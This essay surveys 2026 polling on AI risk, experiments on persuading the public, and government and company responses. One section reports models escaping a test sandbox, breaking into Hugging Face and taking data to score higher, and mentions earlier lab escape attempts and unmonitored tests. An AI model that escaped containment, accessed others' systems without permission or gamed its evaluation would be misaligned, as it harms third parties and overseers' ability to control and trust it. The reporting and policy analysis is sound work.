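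Most people also wanted precautions. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked about the pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar results from a survey of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

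These answers do not fit the idea that people overlook dangers of their own making. But most Americans have no part in building AI, so for them it may be more like a reactor that somebody else runs. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes both hope and worry, so perceived benefits do not seem to have removed the worry.

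In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves, which is the danger in the alien and asteroid comparisons. Gilbert would expect this, since people who misuse AI intend the harm. But misuse is also easier to imagine, and people have already seen examples of it.

The picture changes when pollsters don't mention AI. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows what Americans name when they can give any answer they like.

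| Problem, September 2026 | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| The government or poor leadership | 30% |
| High cost of living or inflation | 13% |
| Immigration | 10% |
| War in the Middle East | 7% |
| Advancement of computers or technology | 1% |
| Environment, pollution or climate change | 1% |
| Terrorism | 1% |

The 1% may leave out some people who worry about AI, because Gallup could have counted a fear of losing jobs to AI under unemployment. But only 1% named unemployment. In July, fewer than 0.5% named technology.

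About three-quarters of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, while about one in a hundred considered technology the country's most important problem. Someone can sincerely fear extinction when a pollster brings it up and still think mostly about the price of food. The question may also have increased the first figure, which probably overstates how much people worry from day to day.

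Gallup's list gives little support to the claim about gradual threats. Terrorism is sudden and intentional, yet it got no more mentions than climate change or technology. People were already experiencing the problems at the top of the list or hearing about them every day. A threat that has not yet done much harm seems to rank low whether it would arrive slowly or suddenly.

Concern about AI might not lead to precaution partly because the issue is a low priority, and politicians have little to fear from voters who will decide on other grounds. Another possible reason is that voters who care about AI above all else have no obvious party to choose. In the survey that Labow describes, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, but 39% thought neither party would do a good job. Opinion was less divided than on climate change, however, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans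 saying that AI was developing too fast. A politician from either party could therefore support precautions without opposing most of their own voters.

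## What moves people and governments to take precautions against AI?

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want precautions against AI, so convincing them of the danger may not be the main obstacle. Experiments show that an article or a talk can make people more worried about AI within an hour, but they have not shown that this leads people to act. Governments and AI companies took some precautions in 2026, mostly after companies disclosed what their models could do or had done.

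### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised questions and counterarguments for 35 minutes. Before and after the event, the audience answered the same survey question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies continued largely unimpeded.

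Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70% after the event. This overstates the change, because respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median could only stay the same or jump. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times. Of the other 35 people, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

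Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

The audience was far from typical. About 180 people came to a talk with an alarming title, and only 89 of them completed both surveys. Their median estimate was already 50% before the talk, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. There was no comparison group, so the mood in the room may have had more effect than the arguments. One of the two researchers also gave the talk. Priorities had little room to change, because 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (96% did afterwards). Nobody checked whether the audience still held the new views a month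 later or had acted on them.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found a similar result among people who had not chosen to attend a talk. They recruited 97 Americans online to read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers thought AI's effect on society was worse and had less confidence in safety testing. Oddly, their answers about humans losing control of AI did not clearly change. This was also a before-and-after comparison, but another 718 people in the study read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described it in human terms. That wording made little or no difference, so what an article says about the danger probably matters more than whether it makes AI sound like a person.

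### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think people should talk less about extinction because such talk distracts from harms that AI is already causing. *Nature* took this view in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar* criticises the editorial, arguing that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This argument does not settle whether talking about extinction does distract from present harms.

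Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to read nothing or to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were among people who read about existential risks than among those who read nothing.

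| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not measured this way | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | Not measured this way | +0.12, uncertain |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, uncertain |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, uncertain |

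Only the −0.42 estimate suggests a distraction, and the third and largest experiment did not repeat it. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, we would expect three or four of those tests to look significant at the usual 5% level, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the −0.42 estimate fell just short of significance.

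Warnings of extinction therefore do not seem to make individuals care less about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such warnings could still affect which problems institutions fund and regulate. That worry is reasonable. A person can easily worry about both, but if a regulator with 20 staff assigns 15 of them to extinction, only 5 are left to work on biased hiring software.

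### Dates and messages

If people neglect distant threats, telling them that AI will arrive soon should make them want more precautions. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 Americans, in an experiment summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They told some participants that AI able to replace workers in many jobs would arrive in 2026, told others 2030 or 2060, and gave the rest no date.

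Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs, and they did not increase support for limiting automation, retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income. Taken together, the three forecasts increased concern, but not support for any policy. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable. This counts against the importance of imminence, one of Gilbert's four features, although losing a job is very different from a catastrophe.

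The experiment varied when AI would arrive but not how abruptly. No published experiment appears to vary how suddenly an AI catastrophe would happen, or whether people or the AI itself would cause it. So the idea behind the alien and asteroid comparisons, that people would take AI more seriously if it seemed to arrive suddenly from outside, is still untested.

Campaigners have tested which messages about AI persuade people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages on six themes would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

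This method only ranks the messages, so one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. Nobody in the test had to sign anything, either. The campaigners' own focus groups also give a reason to doubt that jobs are the best subject. People cared a lot about their work but rarely connected it with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid thinking about extinction because it reminds them of death and resembles nothing they have experienced. They acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, was an exception, and credit it with influencing opinion and policy. They think it had this effect because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If this is right, a real incident might do more than an argument to make an AI catastrophe believable.

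### A real incident

A *warning shot* is a limited AI-caused harm or near miss that reveals a larger danger before it arrives. Many people used the term for an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, its models escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained information that helped them score higher on the test. The immediate damage was limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

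The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI at the time, on separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified and no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as implausible.

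This is suggestive, but the firm did not assign people to the two scripts at random and gives no figures for the effect. It also changed other parts of the script. The August version, for example, admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more willing to listen.

In the July round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, including a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. So campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction before asking them to support rules.

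Most participants did not know about the best-known AI incident of the year until someone told them. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 960 Americans. Most respondents knew about failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that began with how a company designed or released a model. The public can learn of an escape from a company's test environment only if somebody reports it.

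The law did not require OpenAI to report this incident. California and New York have laws on reporting serious AI incidents, but Booth explains that they apply only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says an earlier version would have covered this incident and blames lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change.

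### Will warning shots work?

Some people think that a frightening incident, or "warning shot", will persuade governments to act while there is still time. In a letter of 4 September 2026, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws wrote that recent incidents "should serve as a warning shot to us all". They called on AI companies to work together to slow development until they had made progress on safety.

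Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that incidents will be enough. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that early signs will be easy to explain away. When models tried to escape in laboratory tests, for example, people could say that it happened rarely, that the tests were contrived or that the models were only playing a role. The shifting baseline applies here too, because each new attempt is only slightly more serious than the last, and by the time it happens the subject is old news.

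They also expect people to learn the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. They argue that an AI capable enough to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster people survive will probably involve a weaker system. If a terrorist used such a system to design a germ, AI companies could say that the real problem was terrorists and that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against them.

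Soares and Yudkowsky's main historical example is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, some experts worried about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but Soares and Yudkowsky think even a small chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest research. As of August 2025, most of that research was continuing around the world.

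Soares and Yudkowsky use the attacks of 11 September 2001 to show that an event can have a large effect when a plan already exists. Some American officials had wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government before the attacks, and afterwards the United States did so, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that people who want AI rules should prepare them before a disaster. Kingdon and Birkland came to much the same view from studying US policy. However, the Iraq example also shows that the plan that is ready may be the wrong one.

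The Hugging Face incident partly contradicts this pessimism. It happened to a company outside a laboratory, and people in the industry took it seriously. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training its models (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). OpenAI also shut down and encrypted the unreleased model involved.

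But an OpenAI staff member told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. The earlier escapes had evidently not led OpenAI to contain its models properly. One incident also can't show whether warnings will come early enough. If AI improves steadily, some systems should be able to escape, as one did in July, before any can avoid being shut down, but the time between those two points could be very short if progress suddenly speeds up.

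### What came first in 2026

The order of events helps to show which responses an incident could have caused.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic discloses that its unreleased Mythos model can find and exploit long-hidden security flaws |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to coordinate a global pause |
| June | An executive order sets up voluntary government access to models before release |
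| 12 June | The US government uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models until 1 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| From September | AI-assisted cyberattacks rise sharply |
| September | Amodei calls for a slowdown |
| November | Amodei proposes legislation |

The government's strongest measures came before the Hugging Face incident. Axios attributes the Trump administration's new role as a gatekeeper to the April disclosure about Mythos, a model that had found flaws unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. So the administration responded to what the model could do before it had caused serious harm, although hacking was already a familiar danger to security officials.

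The June order gave the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that this was not a licence. But the administration then forced Anthropic to withdraw models and asked OpenAI to limit a release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls this licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the framework has made anyone safer.

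More than 1,200 employees signed the July letter, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. It came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) links the two. The incident more likely attracted signatures than inspired the letter, because Anthropic had already asked for something similar in June and OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which probably took more than a few days.

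thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a letter that said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI development. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to create those tools, but did not ask companies to slow down. The post argues for starting early because countries will otherwise be unable to coordinate, or will have to do so in much worse ways.

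The cyberattacks that followed in autumn did more widespread harm than the Hugging Face incident. In November, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, or about eight times the daily rate in spring. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches.

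Yet the official responses were mainly warnings and security advice. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Warnings and advice may be a sensible response, but the attacks also resemble a creeping crisis, because thousands of separate breaches gave officials no single event to respond to. The attacks came after the June controls and the July letter, so they cannot explain either.

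Amodei's proposals were more specific than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block dangerous training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If companies would otherwise produce such a model every six months, the wait would lengthen that interval by a third to a half. This would leave time for tests, but not for a legislature to respond to the results.

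David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The objection has some force because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford evaluators more easily than a new one. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the most powerful models. Amodei's proposals would also restrict his own company, and a rule that benefits the firm proposing it can still prevent a disaster.

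Other objections to slowing AI development are about money and competition with China. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a slowdown could reduce many people's savings. American companies and officials also fear that China would overtake them if only the United States slowed down.

### When would rivals agree to pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that countries could pause AI development out of self-interest if they thought losing control of AI would be bad enough. Their model compares the harm from losing control, $C$, with the value of being first to build superintelligence safely, which they set to 1.

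A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose two equally strong countries are competing, and the loser gets nothing. If a country that races wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster for both, the figure Roussel and colleagues use. Suppose too that a country that races while the other pauses has a 90% chance of winning, and that the chances are even if both do the same. A country whose rival pauses can expect 0.5 from pausing as well. If it races, it can expect

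$$0.9 \times (0.85 - 0.15\,C)$$

which is less than 0.5 once $C$ is above about 2. If the rival races, the same kind of calculation shows that pausing is better only when $C$ is above about 22.

| Cost of losing control, compared with winning safely | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 times | Race | Race |
| 2 to 22 times | Pause | Race |
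| More than 22 times | Pause | Pause |

In the middle row, each country wants to pause, but only if the other does. Frightening both governments a little more would not help much, because they lack a way to check on each other. This is a good argument for the tools the July letter asked for. In the top row, however, being able to check would make no difference until governments took the danger more seriously.

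Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving toward that view of the danger, citing open letters by scientists and polls of the public. But these provide little direct evidence of what American or Chinese leaders believe.

### Indicators, thresholds and standing bodies

The evidence on other threats suggests three measures that could help people respond to AI in time. The simplest is to report some capabilities as yes-or-no indicators, like the frozen-lake graph in the Princeton experiment. An indicator could record whether any model has escaped a test environment and reached another company's computers, or whether one has completed a research project without human help. Most people would understand either more easily than a benchmark score.

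A yes-or-no indicator is useful only once, because after it changes to "yes" it cannot show that things are getting worse. A list of increasingly serious events would stay useful for longer. Yes-or-no indicators based on test scores can also mislead. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it completes at least 50 of 100 test tasks. A model whose true success rate is 48% has a nearly 40% chance of reaching 50 by luck. Publishing the score alongside the yes-or-no result would show when a model is close to the threshold.

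An indicator changes little unless somebody has to act on it. Governments and companies could therefore agree in advance on thresholds and on what to do when a model crosses one, as astronomers have for asteroids whose chance of hitting Earth passes 1%. This would shorten the argument after a warning, when companies have the most to lose from a pause. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that AI developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that companies should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, though the vague word "sufficiently" probably made it easier to agree.

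OpenAI already had a threshold of this kind in July. Its safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk, at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. A threshold is much weaker if the company that would have to pause also decides whether the threshold has been crossed. An outside body could decide instead, but it would need access to the company's tests.

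A standing body could also investigate incidents and near misses. Soares and Yudkowsky point to aviation, where investigators study every crash in detail and fatal accidents happen less than once in 20 million flight hours. They doubt AI companies can learn in the same way, because nobody can yet trace most bad behaviour to a specific cause inside a model. But many causes of the Hugging Face incident lay outside the models, where ordinary investigators could find them. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, told Booth that the test environment was not truly sealed off, and an OpenAI employee said the company did not monitor such tests by default.

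Voters seldom reward preparedness, so the harder problem is keeping such a body funded when nothing is going wrong. A small levy on AI companies would make the body less dependent on yearly budgets. A levy equal to 0.1% of private investment in American AI would raise about $286 million a year at 2025 investment levels. But the body would then lose money if investment fell, which would give it a financial interest in the industry's growth.

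### The costs of alarm

If dangerous models are rare, most alarms will be false even with good tests. Suppose 1 in 100 new models is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it will correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag about 50, so roughly 85% of its alarms will be false. The test may still be worth using if a pause does far less harm than a disaster.

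False alarms do less damage if the first response is small, as it was when astronomers kept watching the asteroid 2024 YR4. An AI company could also start with a week of further tests, and pause training only if the tests confirmed the danger.

Repeated alarms might also make people stop listening, though there is little sign of this so far. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI. That share had held steady through years of public warnings, which had not produced a mass movement either. People could still tire of the warnings if campaigners keep naming dates for a catastrophe and the dates pass without one.

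Alarm can also divide people by party, as it has over climate change. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes how Republican leaders twice failed to stop states from regulating AI, after which Trump ordered work on a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Months later, his own administration was restricting AI models, so the parties' positions are not yet fixed. In the Engagious groups, conservatives disliked "more regulation" as an idea but grudgingly accepted specific rules. Campaigners who want support from both parties should probably describe the rule they want, such as a duty to report escapes, instead of asking for regulation in general.

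Frightened governments may also make poor rules. The US government took two of Anthropic's models away from users in June and restored access less than three weeks later, and Nolan describes its restrictions that summer as having few rules and little transparency. Careful drafting does not guarantee a good rule either. The state laws on reporting incidents took longer to write and still did not cover the Hugging Face incident. Legislators could make emergency rules expire after a year unless they vote to renew them. That would limit the damage from a bad rule, but a good one could also lapse if the public had lost interest.
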